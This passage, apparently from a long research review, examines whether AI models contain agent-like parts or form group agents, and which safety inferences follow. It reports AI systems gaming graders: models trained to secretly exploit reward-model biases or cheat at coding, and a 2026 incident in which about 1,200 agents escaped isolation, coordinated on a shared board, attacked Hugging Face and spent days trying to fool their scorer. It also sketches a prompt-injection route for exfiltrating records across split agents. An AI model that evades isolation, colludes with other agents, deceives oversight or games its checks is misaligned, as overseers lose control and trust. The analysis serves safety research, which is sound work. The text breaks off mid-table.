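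Gurnee and colleagues found a small example of planning when Claude completed a couplet that began "The soldier marched into the night". At the start of the second line, "fight" was already in the J-space, and Claude wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When they replaced "fight" with "light" in the J-space, Claude wrote "morning light" instead of "coming fight", so the planned rhyme had influenced the word before it.

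This shows that Claude can choose an end point and pick earlier words to suit it, but not that it searched through alternatives, as a mesa-optimiser must by definition. The planning also fails the goal test, because Claude planned for the new rhyme as readily as for the old one. To test adaptation properly, one could leave the rhyme alone, prevent Claude from using "morning", and see whether it finds another way to reach "light".

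Two other experiments found something more like a lasting goal, in models trained to misbehave. Developers often use a second AI system, called a reward model, to score answers during training. Marks and colleagues taught a model that reward models have certain biases, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate, and trained it to exploit those biases without telling the user. Gurnee and colleagues then found the words "reward" and "bias" in this model's J-space even on unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared in the J-space of a comparison model without the hidden objective.

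MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a model on documents that described ways to cheat at coding tasks, then rewarded it for succeeding at such tasks. It learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways they had not trained. Later safety training made it behave well in chat, but not on longer coding tasks. When it began to answer ordinary coding requests, words such as "fake" and "secretly" appeared in its J-space.

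The chocolate model's objective persists across many situations, as the goal test requires. But it belongs to the whole model rather than to a part at odds with the rest, just as a shop assistant who secretly earns commission on chocolate is one person with a hidden motive. The coding model is a better candidate for having agent-like parts, because it behaves well in one setting and badly in another, as a divided agent might. However, a single agent that has learned when cheating works might behave the same way. To distinguish a divided agent from a single one, researchers would need to find two sets of aims influencing behavior in the same task.

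### Whether the parts are worth treating as agents

None of these findings passes all three tests:

| Candidate | Goal of its own | Information of its own | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona features | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Voices in reasoning text | Different roles in a shared task | None found | Not tested |
| Processes outside the J-space | Not shown | Yes | None seen |
| The unspoken "BUT" | No, the preference is the whole model's | Not shown | None seen |
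| Rhyme planning | No, it accepts a new target | Not shown | Partly |
| Trained-in hidden objectives | A lasting goal, but of the whole model | Not tested | Not tested |

Evidence of agent-like parts in trained models bears on a disagreement between Kulveit and one of his readers. The reader thought that treating a single human mind as several agents is a very poor model, and that the idea is far more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists. He expected the first AI systems with general human-level abilities to be similar, in that they would have separate components with different capabilities and tendencies, but treating those components as agents would not be very useful. Kulveit expected such systems to be composites in about the same way as a human mind, which he thinks we can reasonably model as a composite.

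So far the evidence fits the reader's description better. Features that make a model malicious are tendencies, and the process that keeps writing in Spanish is a specialised capability. Dehaene and Naccache's account of the brain also partly supports his description, since it includes many separate processors but doesn't describe them as having goals.

Kulveit could fairly answer that most of these experiments weren't looking for subagents. Wang and colleagues wanted to explain misalignment, and Gurnee and colleagues wanted to find concepts that a model could report. The J-space would also be a poor place to look for hidden subagents. The method detects only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and it lists them without showing how they relate to one another, so it could miss an alliance between two parts.

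His view also doesn't require the whole to dominate its parts. He gives the example of a university's Tea Appreciation Society, a superagent with very little power over its members. A model might likewise be a weak whole made of stronger parts. But then its parts should be easier to detect than the whole, as they are in the society, and these experiments have mostly found the whole easier to detect. Claude as a whole has preferences about animal welfare and food prices, and so far nobody has needed to ascribe different preferences to its parts to predict what it will do.

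## Agency that appears only in groups of AI systems

Experiments on single models have so far found few parts worth treating as agents. Another objection to reductionism starts from groups of models. Even if researchers understood every member of a group, the group might pursue something that none of its members wants. The argument is:

1. A group of AI systems can pursue a goal that none of its members has.
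2. The group's goal predicts its behaviour better than the members' goals do.
3. So studying the members is not enough to understand the group.

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Hammond, Chan and colleagues, including Kulveit, name emergent agency as one of seven factors that could make groups of advanced AI agents dangerous. They define it as qualitatively different goals or capabilities appearing when harmless independent systems or behaviours combine.

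In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any task people routinely do. They argue that AGI may first arise as a "patchwork" of narrower systems with complementary skills. Citing List and Pettit, they suggest that such systems could form group agents, as people form corporations, with beliefs and motives that may differ from their members'.

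### Capabilities without new goals

Hammond and colleagues' definition covers both goals and capabilities, but the argument depends on goals. In Tomašev and colleagues' main example, a group of AI agents has a new capability but not a new goal. One agent has to write a financial analysis. It asks a second agent to find news and company filings, a third to extract figures such as revenue from the filings, and a fourth to run code that looks for trends. It then combines the results into a summary. None of the four could have produced the analysis alone, but the first agent had the goal of producing it from the start.

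Tomašev and colleagues propose recognising a network as a patchwork AGI when it routinely solves tasks that no single member can, across a wide enough range of subjects. A network could pass this test without having any goal of its own.

They also describe a second route to AGI, in which agents trade with one another and prices guide what each agent does. AGI would then be less an entity than a "state of affairs", they say. A market can look like an agent. If a flood closes the main road into a city, bread soon arrives by another road, as if the market wanted to feed the city. But if the poorer districts run out of money, bread stops arriving there. An observer who assumes the market aims to feed the city will predict only the first case correctly, while one who knows that the bakers want to earn a living will predict both.

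### Goals that no member has

Simple devices show that the first premise is nonetheless true. Suppose a heater switches on when a room falls below 20 degrees, and a cooler switches on when it rises above 22. Together they keep the room between 20 and 22 degrees, which is not the goal of either device. This does not support the second premise, because anyone who knows the two settings can predict everything the pair will do.

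A more serious example is the three workers whose firm buys a safety guard they all oppose. Three language models that voted on the same premises would reach the same result. But here too, the voting rule and the members' views on the premises are enough to predict the outcome.

It is sometimes easier to predict what an animal group will do from a goal ascribed to the group than from the rules its members follow. Suppose each fish in a school swims more slowly in darker water and stays close to its neighbours. The fish on the brighter side then move faster than the others, and the school turns towards the dark. No fish needs to know which direction is darker. An observer who treats the school as having the goal of reaching dark water can predict its heading without tracking every fish. The members' rules give better predictions if a net separates one fish from the rest, because a fish that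 follows only these two rules has no way to find the dark side by itself.

*Collective Sensing as Emergent Bayesian Inference* (2026) takes this approach further by modelling a school of fish that, as a whole, has a belief about where the water gets darker. It hypothesises that the school's collective movement carries out the inference. The paper uses active inference, a theory that treats both beliefs and goals as predictions. It cites an earlier study that mapped a population of active-inference agents onto a single group-level agent. It also cites Heins and colleagues, who derived such a mapping for the Ising model, a simplified picture of a magnet in which each atom's spin influences its neighbours. They treated each spin as an agent and showed that the whole network performs inference.

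These mappings show that one theory can describe a group and its members at the same time, as Kulveit hoped. But if the theory also fits a magnet, its ability to describe a group is weak evidence that the group is an agent. To be stronger evidence, the description has to predict something that would be hard to predict without it.

### A test for structure beyond the individuals

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) developed a way to measure whether a group of language models is more than a collection of individuals. He had groups of ten agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-4.1, play a guessing game. Each agent proposed a whole number, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low. They didn't see one another's guesses or know how many players there were.

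Agents that all behave alike do badly at this game. If the target is 103 and all ten always guess the same number, the total is a multiple of ten and never 103. They also tend to overshoot and then undershoot together. To succeed, some have to guess higher than others.

Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three sets of instructions. The first explained only the game. The second also gave every agent a persona, with a name, an occupation, personality traits and values. The third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

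One of his tests asks whether the state of the group predicts its own future better than the individual agents do:

S = I(*V* now; *V* next) − Σ I(*X*ₖ now; *V* next)

Here *V* is the group's error (the total minus the target), and *X*ₖ is how far agent *k*'s guess is from an equal share of the target. I(A; B) is the mutual information between A and B, the number of bits by which learning A reduces uncertainty about B. The sum is over all the agents. A positive score means that the group's current error gives more information about its next error than the agents' guesses do when we measure the information from each guess separately and add the results.

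A pair of lamps can get a positive score. Suppose the first lamp goes on or off at random every minute, and a circuit sets the second so that the lamps match in one minute and differ in the next. Let *V* be whether they match. Knowing whether they match now gives one bit of information about whether they will match in a minute. Seeing only one lamp gives none, so the score is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. Now suppose both lamps are always in the same state and switch between on and off every minute, and let *V* be whether they are on. Knowing *V* still gives one bit about its value a minute later, but so does seeing either lamp alone, so the score is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. The test therefore gives low scores to groups whose members all carry the same information.

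Riedl calls information that agents provide only jointly synergy, and information that they share redundancy. He used two further measures to find where the synergy was. One is how much the current guesses of three agents together reveal about the group's next error. The other is how much the three reveal beyond what the best two of them do. The results were as follows, where *p* is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect:

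| Measure | Plain instructions | Personas | Personas and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group predicts itself beyond its individual members | Yes (*p* = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶) | Yes (*p* = 6.6 × 10⁻⁷) | Yes (*p* = 0.02) |
| Three agents predict the group's next error | No (*p* = 0.97) | No (*p* = 0.85) | Yes (*p* = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴) |
| Three agents predict more than the best two | Slightly (*p* = 0.026) | About zero | About zero |

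A separate test on pairs of agents also found synergy under all three sets of instructions. Agents with personas differed from one another more consistently, and the instruction to think about others sharpened these differences. Riedl concludes that the right instructions can turn a mere collection of agents into an integrated collective. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes the results similarly, as a move from chaotic to stable collective behaviour.

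The evidence that the groups are more than the sum of their parts is weaker than this suggests. In the first test, Riedl compared each group with shuffled versions of its own data, and only about 3.5 per cent of the groups had a *p*-value below 0.05, when chance alone would produce about 5 per cent. The overall result is strong only because he pooled hundreds of groups.

The groups that Riedl considers most integrated also had the weakest evidence of synergy in the first row of the table. The penalty for shared information may explain that, since these agents' guesses had come to reveal more of the same information. But the second row supports the reductionist. Only in these groups did the latest guesses of three members help predict what the group would do next, and the third member's guess added almost nothing to the prediction from the best pair. Riedl also attributes the groups' stability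 to alignment between pairs.

The experiment also did not involve an emergent goal. Every agent was told that the numbers had to add up to the target, so the group's goal was also each member's goal. Riedl warns against inferring sophisticated cognition from synergy, noting that synergy also occurs in simple systems such as the spread of contagion.

The link to performance was modest. The three sets of instructions led to similar rates of success. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups with both did better (*p* = 0.014). The evidence that the instruction to think about others helped by increasing synergy fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.053). Three other large models gave broadly similar results, while the small Llama-3.1-8B usually kept swinging between too high and too low. One of the large models, Qwen3, sometimes got stuck in reasoning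 loops while trying to interpret the group's feedback.

Riedl was not trying to show that groups beat single models, and this game would be poorly suited to that purpose. A single player who knew the target was between 1 and 100 could find it in at most seven guesses by halving the range each time. In Riedl's preliminary trials, each extra member reduced the odds of success by about 8 per cent.

### How 1,200 agents organised themselves

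A harder case for reductionism is an incident in July 2026 in which AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills called ExploitGym. It meant to isolate them from one another, but many found a way to leave messages in a software store they all used. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main source on how they organised. METR evaluates AI models, and its investigators worked at OpenAI for six days with a researcher from Redwood Research.

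On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task set up the main message board by asking for help. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 joined the attack. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of a single internal research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The board soon had something like managers. Ten hours after the board began, its founder handed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger computing budget, and the newcomer became a coordinator. While it was active, the coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board, and many recipients passed on parts of the work. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with it. When the attack began, other agents took over most of the coordination and assigned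 members to specialised "lanes".

The agents also developed rules that let them claim ownership of a shared resource, ask others to hold off, or veto a proposal. In one case, the owner of a shared file stopped responding and the file disappeared. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to restore the file because only the owner was supposed to do so. It looked at what another agent had done in a similar situation, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked it. In another case, an agent asked the board whether it could email a researcher to request access to a dataset. A second agent vetoed this as social engineering, and the first obeyed.

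But the rules often failed. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, then went ahead when nobody had replied. Some agents complained that others ignored their requests to hold off. Another agent mistakenly posted under the wrong name and set off an action it hadn't intended. After that, at least 19 agents began signing messages cryptographically, but they signed only 429 messages in the period METR studied. Most of the traffic was less formal. Apart from files, METR classified about 37,000 messages as sharing information or ideas, and about 3,800 as coordination.

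### What the agents wanted

The agents with impossible tasks tried to get the automated scorer to pass them anyway. They had quickly worked out how to produce the correct answers, but believed that the scorer would also read the records of their work and reject answers obtained by the wrong method. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the agents could have submitted the answers and passed. The false belief spread through the board and led the agents to spend days together researching ways to fool the scorer.

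METR used AI agents to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour for recruitment. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
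| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping the other agents | 21 |

Many agents also worked on things that could not help with their own tasks. Some accepted a high risk of failing so that others could learn from the result. The coordinator appointed recruiters to find agents that had nearly used up their budgets and persuade them to take part in such experiments. One agent promised to take part, then tried to delay by two hours. A recruiter told it that its chances were already ruined and that the information could save hundreds of others, and it appears to have agreed. But another agent cancelled an experiment it had invented, minutes before submitting its answer, because it judged that the risk to its task outweighed the benefit to the group.

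These findings have limits. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long. METR warns that this model tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying and may have exaggerated how well they coordinated. METR also did not check the table of reasons carefully, and agents' written reasoning is in any case an imperfect guide to why they act as they do.

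### One agent, a coalition or many copies

Some evidence supports describing the incident as hundreds of copies of one model doing the same thing in the same situation. Two agents seem to have invented personal mailboxes independently, about five hours apart. Agents often understood cryptic messages immediately, which METR suggests may be because copies of a model with similar tasks share so much context.

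But similarity alone can't explain the division of labour. An agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it can't see how the scorer treats that answer. Agents that were about to submit used the board to arrange for reports to reach others that were still running, and this is how the group learned part of the command that started the scorer. METR thinks no lone agent could have run experiments of this kind. If the agents had only been acting alike, cutting off their communication would have made little difference.

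The opposite description is that the board was a single agent. It had some of what Pettit requires of a group agent. Its members had procedures for dealing with new situations and could change plans quickly. On 11 July, hundreds of them dropped other projects within hours to join the attack. Some of the procedures outlasted the members who devised them. Many of the agents, including all eleven that METR identified as the main coordinators of the attack, had stopped running by early on 12 July. After METR's period of study, another set of agents found the board and adopted its practice of signing messages.

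Several coordinators gave instructions at once, though, and nobody had the authority to settle what the board as a whole believed or would do. A veto worked if the recipient saw it in time and chose to respect it. If two agents had made incompatible promises to an outsider on the board's behalf, nothing would have determined which promise the board had to keep.

"Coalition" fits better than either of these descriptions. Its members had their own tasks and budgets, weighed the resources a project would take, and usually worked together because a general method of fooling the scorer would help them all. But it differed from the coalitions in Ngo's theory, whose members will lie or leave when it suits them and therefore need procedures that each has reason to follow honestly. METR did not notice agents trying to benefit from the others' work without contributing, and found only a few explicit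 trades. Copies that are already inclined to help one another need such procedures less. Tomašev and colleagues similarly say that using copies of one base model can reduce misalignment within a collective.

This bears on the first premise of the argument from emergent agency. Some of the board's members shared its main goal, which was to find a general way to fool the scorer. METR lists this as one of the coordinator's two main objectives and describes it as an objective shared by the agents with impossible tasks. The case is better described as one where the agents had a goal that most of them would not have had alone. An agent working alone needs only to pass its own task. A method that also works on other agents' tasks becomes worth the extra effort when those agents can use it and help find it.

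The second premise is not much stronger. From the members' goals, an observer could have predicted that interest in the attack would fade if it revealed nothing useful, just as they could have by ascribing to the board the goal of learning about the scorer. The coordinator, for example, seemed to lose interest when the agents it had assigned to look for a connection to their test found none.

### Whether testing one copy would have been enough

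A reductionist can explain the incident without mentioning a group mind, because the agents, their instructions, the shared software store and the messages between them produced everything that happened. METR itself explains the incident this way. In its account, the agents suddenly turned to the attack because one found a method, another reproduced it, and a third set up a place on the board to organise the work.

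The reductionist can add that nearly all the agents were copies of one model. If that model is disposed to join other agents in cheating, testing a single copy should reveal the disposition. One OpenAI researcher noted that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, though METR did not investigate whether this explained their behaviour.

Such a test would need to give the copy a board with messages from other agents, which researchers could write themselves. A copy alone in its sandbox has no peers, so it can't show an inclination to help them. Researchers would also need to repeat the test many times, because copies of the same model did not always make the same choice. At least one agent recognised the attack as malicious and decided not to take part. Nobody outside OpenAI has been able to run such a test on the model that was mainly responsible. METR could not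 query it, and OpenAI said that it had deactivated the model and that its own researchers could not use it either.

Even a perfect test of one copy might not predict what many copies will do. Suppose that every copy will join an attack once at least 50 others have joined, but not before. A researcher could discover this threshold by showing one copy a series of fake boards with more and more participants. But in a group of 1,200 copies, the outcome also depends on how many join by accident. If 49 do, no others follow, but if 50 do, all the others follow, even though the copies have the same disposition in both cases.

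There is some evidence that the real agents responded to one another in this way. One noted that the attack was outside the intended scope of its work, then added: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." But participation rose from about 20 per cent to more than 90 per cent of the agents on the board after one of them found a method that worked, so they may have been responding to the better chance of success as much as to the number of peers taking part.

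The example of the 50 participants is compatible with the reductionist's explanation, because the outcome depends only on the copies' shared disposition, the number of accidental starters and the ability to see who has joined. But the example also shows that reductionists have to study how the parts respond to one another, not just each part alone, and then work out or simulate what happens when there are many of them.

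### Which of the four claims is in trouble

Emergent agency of this kind is weak emergence, so it is compatible with both the part claim and the dependence claim. Riedl's measure detects information that is missing from each member alone, but the members together still determine that information. In the lamp example, an observer has to look at both lamps to see whether they match, but needs no other information.

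Only the explanation claim is at risk, because it says that the best way to predict an agent's behavior is from its parts. It fails wherever a group's goal predicts the group's behavior better, as may be true of where a school of fish will swim next. So far, neither the guessing game nor the Hugging Face incident is a clear case of this among AI systems. Researchers could test the claim directly by telling one forecaster the group's supposed goal and another the members' goals and the rules by which they communicate, then asking both to predict what the group will do in situations neither has seen.

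A group of AI agents that became an agent itself would be an example of the subagent claim, since it would be made of smaller agents. But emergent agency weakens one reason for believing that claim about other agents, which is that a whole can only have a goal if its parts already have similar goals. A heater and a cooler can together keep a room between 20 and 22 degrees, although neither has that goal. If goals can arise from the way parts interact, then finding a goal in a person or a language model gives us no reason to expect smaller versions of it inside.

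## Which safety conclusions follow and which do not

If a whole can have a goal that none of its parts has, then a fact about the parts may not carry over to the whole, or the reverse. People who argue about AI safety often assume that it does. Five inferences are common:

1. Every part of a system is safe, so the system is safe.
2. A system is dangerous, so one of its parts has a dangerous goal.
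3. A system has many parts, so it is easier to check than one large model.
4. A system has conflicting parts, so it will turn into a single maximiser. (Others infer that it will stay divided.)
5. A person has goals, so an AI can be aligned with that person's goals.

### From safe parts to a safe whole

The dependence claim says that the parts and their relations together fix the facts about the whole, so it allows safe parts to be arranged into a dangerous system. The first inference therefore doesn't follow from it. That inference requires that we can tell whether a system is harmful by examining each part on its own, which is a stronger claim than any of the four.

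The best defence of inferring that a system is safe because its parts are safe comes from engineering. *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, by Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, proposes building AI systems from deliberately limited agents. Each agent's contract would specify what inputs it may receive, which tools and data it may use, and what records it must keep. If every agent keeps to its contract, and the contracts together rule out some harm, then that harm can't happen. This argument is valid, but its second condition is about the contracts in combination, so checking each agent separately isn't enough.

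Small failure rates also add up. If a system has 100 parts that each work 99 per cent of the time and fail independently, the chance that none fails is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. For the whole system to run without a failure 99 per cent of the time, each part could fail only about once in 10,000 runs. If the parts are copies of one model and always fail together, the chance of no failure rises to 99 per cent, but any failure affects all 100 at once.

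A system can also do harm when every part works as intended. Hyland and colleagues warn against giving one agent private data, untrusted web content and unrestricted communication with the outside world, because a web page could contain instructions to send the data to a thief. Suppose a company therefore divides these powers among three agents. One reads customer records, one reads web pages and one sends emails. Each is harmless alone, but if they carry out one another's requests, the web agent can read a malicious page, ask for the records and have them emailed to the thief.

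The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of parts. A hundred parts form 4,950 pairs. If each pair has a one in 1,000 chance of combining in a harmful way, and we treat the pairs as independent, the chance that no pair does so is about 0.7 per cent. If one part acts as a coordinator and the others communicate only with it, only 99 pairs interact, and the chance of no harmful combination rises to about 91 per cent. But if the coordinator passes on everything it receives, the other pairs can interact through it.

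### From a dangerous whole to a dangerous part

The second inference needs both the subagent claim and the assumption that a whole gets its goals from parts that already have them. The dependence claim supports only the weaker conclusion that something about the parts or their relations makes the system dangerous.

It still makes sense to look for the components responsible for a failure, though a component can be responsible for harm without aiming at it. Subtracting a single persona feature suppressed the misbehaviour of badly trained copies of GPT-4o, but nobody has shown that the feature has a goal. For systems made of separate agents, Hyland and colleagues suggest using causal experiments to find the responsible components, so that developers can correct those and leave the rest alone.

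Suppose a pharmacy uses two AI agents. One reminds patients whenever they are entitled to renew a prescription, and the other approves any renewal that matches the previous prescription. A patient who needed strong painkillers for a few weeks after breaking a leg is still taking them a year later. Without the reminders, most patients would have stopped when the leg healed, and without the automatic approvals, a doctor would have stopped them.

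Removing either agent prevents the harm, so an experiment that removed one at a time would find both responsible. But one agent is trying to make sure nobody runs out of medicine, and the other is trying to save doctors' time. A developer who relied on the second inference would find no malicious motive and might conclude that the pharmacy was safe. The pharmacy needs a rule about how the agents work together, such as requiring a doctor to review any painkiller that a patient renews more than once.

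### Keeping the parts from working against the whole

Some parts of an agent, though, may really have dangerous goals. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) criticise traditional models of rational action for treating an agent as cleanly separated from its environment. Their earlier essay *Subsystem Alignment* (2018), also published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the related problem of an agent having adversaries among its own parts as well as outside. Subsystem alignment means keeping the parts from working at cross purposes or pursuing goals that nobody intended.

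Demski and Garrabrant don't accept the subagent claim. They think intelligence must ultimately come from parts that are not intelligent, but they worry that some of the parts between those and the whole agent could be agents.

To illustrate this, they imagine an agent with two subsystems. One tries to form accurate beliefs, and the other uses those beliefs to judge how well it is doing. If the second becomes much more capable than the first, it may find it easier to fool the first than to do well. They concede that treating the two subsystems as separate agents is not very realistic, but they think such conflicts are hard to avoid.

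They therefore want designs to be robust to relative scale, meaning that a design should work even if some of its parts are much more powerful than others. Generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fakes, such as images, and another tries to detect them, lack this property. If either network becomes too strong, the training signal disappears and neither can learn. Similarly, an agent with intelligent parts shouldn't rely on outsmarting them.

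They give three reasons why an agent might end up with conflicting parts:

- Subgoals. An agent that builds houses may delegate the stairs. A part that cares only about stairs might fill the house with them, so it should care about stairs only as part of a house. But if it has to consider everything about the house, it becomes a second house-builder and the delegation has saved no work.
- Pointers. It is hard to ask a part to do a job without also giving it a reason to convince the rest of the system that it is doing the job.
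- Search. Training may produce a mesa-optimiser whose goal differs from the one its designers had in mind. For example, a search for a good pizza-maker might find a system that enjoys kneading dough. That system would do well in training, but given unlimited flour it might never get round to baking.

One possible remedy is to use parts that aren't agents. For example, an agent building a house could search through possible staircases without creating anything that cares about stairs. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that this is enough if the search is powerful, because any optimiser the search finds will have an incentive to act as an agent.

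Another remedy is to limit the subagents. Suppose an agent wants caffeine and starts a subagent to get coffee. If the coffee machine is broken and the agent decides to have tea, the subagent should stop rather than take the agent to a café. A time limit or an off switch would help, although tight limits may also keep the subagent from having useful ideas.

Testing can't guarantee that a part has no hidden goal. In a simplified version of the problem, a safe program prints only 1s, and printing a single 0 is a catastrophe. A tester who can't understand the code can only watch the output, and even a very short program can print 1 a trillion times before it prints a 0.

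Let BB(*L*) be the longest time that any program of length *L* takes to print its first 0, counting only programs that ever print one. This is a version of the Busy Beaver function, which grows faster than any computable function. So no computable rule for how long to test programs of each length will always be enough. The average wait also grows faster than any computable function, because the number of programs of length *L* grows only exponentially. Even if all but the slowest program printed a 0 immediately, the average would still be at least BB(*L*) divided by an exponential.

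The result rules out certainty from testing alone. It doesn't show that trained models are likely to contain such traps. Researchers who can read some of a model's internal activity also have more evidence than its output alone. Experiments on trained models have so far found no part with a goal clearly opposed to the rest.

### Whether many parts are easier to check than one

The third inference holds only if the explanation claim is true and the parts the designers built are the ones that explain how the system behaves.

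Eric Drexler made the best-known case for modular design in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that general intelligence could take the form of a comprehensive set of AI services, including the service of developing new services. Agents would be just one kind of product. Ngo, who had discussed the ideas with Drexler, called them important in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) but was sceptical about many of the conclusions.

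In a later essay, Drexler contrasts a single agent with what he calls an open agency. To build a factory, for example, several models would propose plans and others would criticise them. Separate agents would then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, each with a budget and a deadline, while others monitored the results. Unlike a single agent, which might keep its plan hidden, an open agency has to write its plan down so that other components can follow it. People can then read the plan too and reject it if it is poorly explained.

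Drexler's *Framework for a Hypercapable World* goes further, arguing that a system's structure can make its results trustworthy even without a guarantee that every component is reliable. Human institutions work this way. Nobody working on a Moon landing understands all of it, and the people involved have their own ambitions, but planning, review and limited authority keep the project on course. If he is right, safe parts are neither sufficient nor necessary for a safe whole.

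The advantage of building a system from smaller agents is clearest for limits on what each agent can do. Suppose a company's AI system pays invoices. One agent reads them, another matches them to orders, and a third can pay up to £1,000 at a time to suppliers on an approved list. An auditor can verify the limit and the list by reading a few lines of ordinary code, without knowing how the agents make decisions. The auditor would have no such simple check if one large model had full access to the company's bank account.

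Even so, the payment agent could send £900 to the same supplier 500 times. Each payment would be within the limit, and the company would lose £450,000. To prevent this, the company also needs a limit on total payments. If a system has ten parts and each can be in ten states, checking the parts separately means examining 100 states, but the whole system has ten billion possible combinations. Modularity makes the whole easier to check only if the connections between the parts are restricted enough that most of these combinations don't matter.

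What limits each part also matters. Hyland and colleagues compare two chess players, one that looks up stored positions and one that searches ahead. More memory improves only the first, and more computing time improves only the second. A developer who doesn't know which resource limits an agent could accidentally remove that limit during a routine upgrade.

Drexler points out that dividing a task into roles does not necessarily make each part less capable, since a large, highly capable model could fill any or all of them. In that case, each part may be as hard to understand as the single model it replaced. The parts may also make the same mistakes. Suppose a planner proposes a dangerous plan once in 100 attempts and a critic misses one dangerous plan in 20. If their errors are independent, a dangerous plan gets through once in 2,000 attempts. If the critic is a copy of the planner and shares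 all its errors, a dangerous plan gets through once in 100 attempts, the same rate as with no critic.

Drexler answers the worry that a system's parts might collude by predicting that practical systems will give their components opposing roles (such as competitor and critic), different training and limited communication. In the Hugging Face incident, hundreds of copies of one model helped one another without being rewarded for it. The copies had neither different training nor opposing roles, so the incident isn't a counterexample, but it shows what can happen when developers leave those conditions out.

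Hyland and colleagues discuss several other limits:

- Interactions among simple agents may be harder to predict than a single model. They reply that people can read the messages between agents, whereas a model's internal activity is hard to translate into human concepts. This helps only if the agents can't communicate secretly.
- The agent that assigns the work could become a new monolith. If it has all the information and unrestricted authority, the system has the same central point of failure as before. They suggest limiting its mandate or dividing the job among several agents.
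- Useful abilities may be inseparable from dangerous ones, since planning and persuasion can serve good or bad ends. Designers can still separate planning from carrying out the plan, and proposing an action from approving it.
- Some work, such as open-ended research, may be hard to divide, and coordinating many agents can cost more than it saves.

Developers may also have reasons to build general agents. Drexler argued that such agents offer no compelling advantage over services, but one reader replied that an AI that could simply be told to make money would be very valuable to its owner, regardless of its effect on the economy. Drexler has since conceded that language models weaken one of his arguments, because they show that a single system can have very broad abilities.

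Hyland and colleagues present a position and a research agenda, which includes finding out when modular systems are preferable. For now, the third inference is well supported for what a part can access or spend, but much weaker for what the parts will do together.

### One maximiser or a lasting coalition

Forecasts about divided systems depend on assumptions about bargaining, training pressure and the harm done by internal conflict. The assumptions about bargaining require the parts to be agents, since only agents can bargain, but training can change parts whether or not they are agents.

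The forecast that a divided system will become a single maximiser assumes that its parts can make binding agreements, that training rewards removing waste, and that internal conflict is very wasteful. The best support for this forecast is the argument from contracts, which shows that parts that can make binding agreements gain by filling the gaps in their shared preferences.

The forecast that the system will stay divided assumes that the parts can't trust one another enough to merge, or that they can keep their promises without merging. Ngo defends the forecast partly by arguing that agents have reasons to protect their existing goals even as their concepts change. A medieval believer who wants above all to reach heaven might stop believing in it but keep a related goal, such as avoiding torture. Ngo thinks that old goals can keep influence they gained earlier, and that a more capable agent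 can satisfy them with few of its resources. He acknowledges that training might change the parts without their consent, and that a later version of the agent might break an earlier version's promises.

Suppose two parts share control, and each would get 50 units of what it wants if they never clashed. Conflict wastes a fraction *c* of this, so each gets 50 × (1 − *c*). They could instead merge into one agent run by the second part, which promises to give both parts equal weight. If the second part breaks its promise with probability *p*, leaving the first with nothing, the first can expect 50 × (1 − *p*). The first part therefore gains from merging only if *p* is less than *c*.

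The first part therefore gains from merging only if *p*, the chance that the second part breaks its word, is less than *c*, the share that conflict wastes. If conflict wastes 10 per cent, the first part must be more than 90 per cent sure that the second will keep its word. If conflict wastes 40 per cent, it must be more than 60 per cent sure. So two people could agree that a system has subagents but disagree about its future because they estimate *p* and *c* differently.

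Training complicates both forecasts because it can reduce conflict between the parts without making them agree. It can weaken one part, or it can leave each part in control of different situations. Suppose developers train a model to be brief and to be careful, and the two aims often clash. The model might learn to be brief about recipes and careful about medicine. It would then show no conflict in training, but it would have no general rule for weighing brevity against care. The conflict could return when a kidney patient asks for a recipe, because that request involves both cooking and medicine.

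Knowing that a system is made of smaller agents isn't enough to predict whether it will become a single maximiser or a stable coalition, and neither outcome is safe in itself. A single maximiser can have a bad goal and no internal part that opposes it, while a stable coalition may contain no part that cares about people. A developer who relies on a balance between parts would have to check it again after further training, including on tasks where those parts haven't interacted before.

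### Whose goals an AI should pursue

The fifth inference assumes that a person has one set of goals. In *The self-unalignment problem*, Kulveit and Hadshar (2023) argue that people are not aligned even with themselves, so telling an AI to do what a person wants does not settle what the AI should do.

In their toy model, a person has several parts that have different motivations but share a picture of the world, and a procedure turns what the parts want into action. They say it is sometimes useful to think of the parts as agents and sometimes not. Their argument doesn't depend on the parts being agents, because conflicting desires are enough to raise the problem.

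Suppose someone has to decide whether to work late or go home, and their motivations score the options as follows:

| Option | Career | Family | Rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work late | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Go home | 1 | 5 | 5 |

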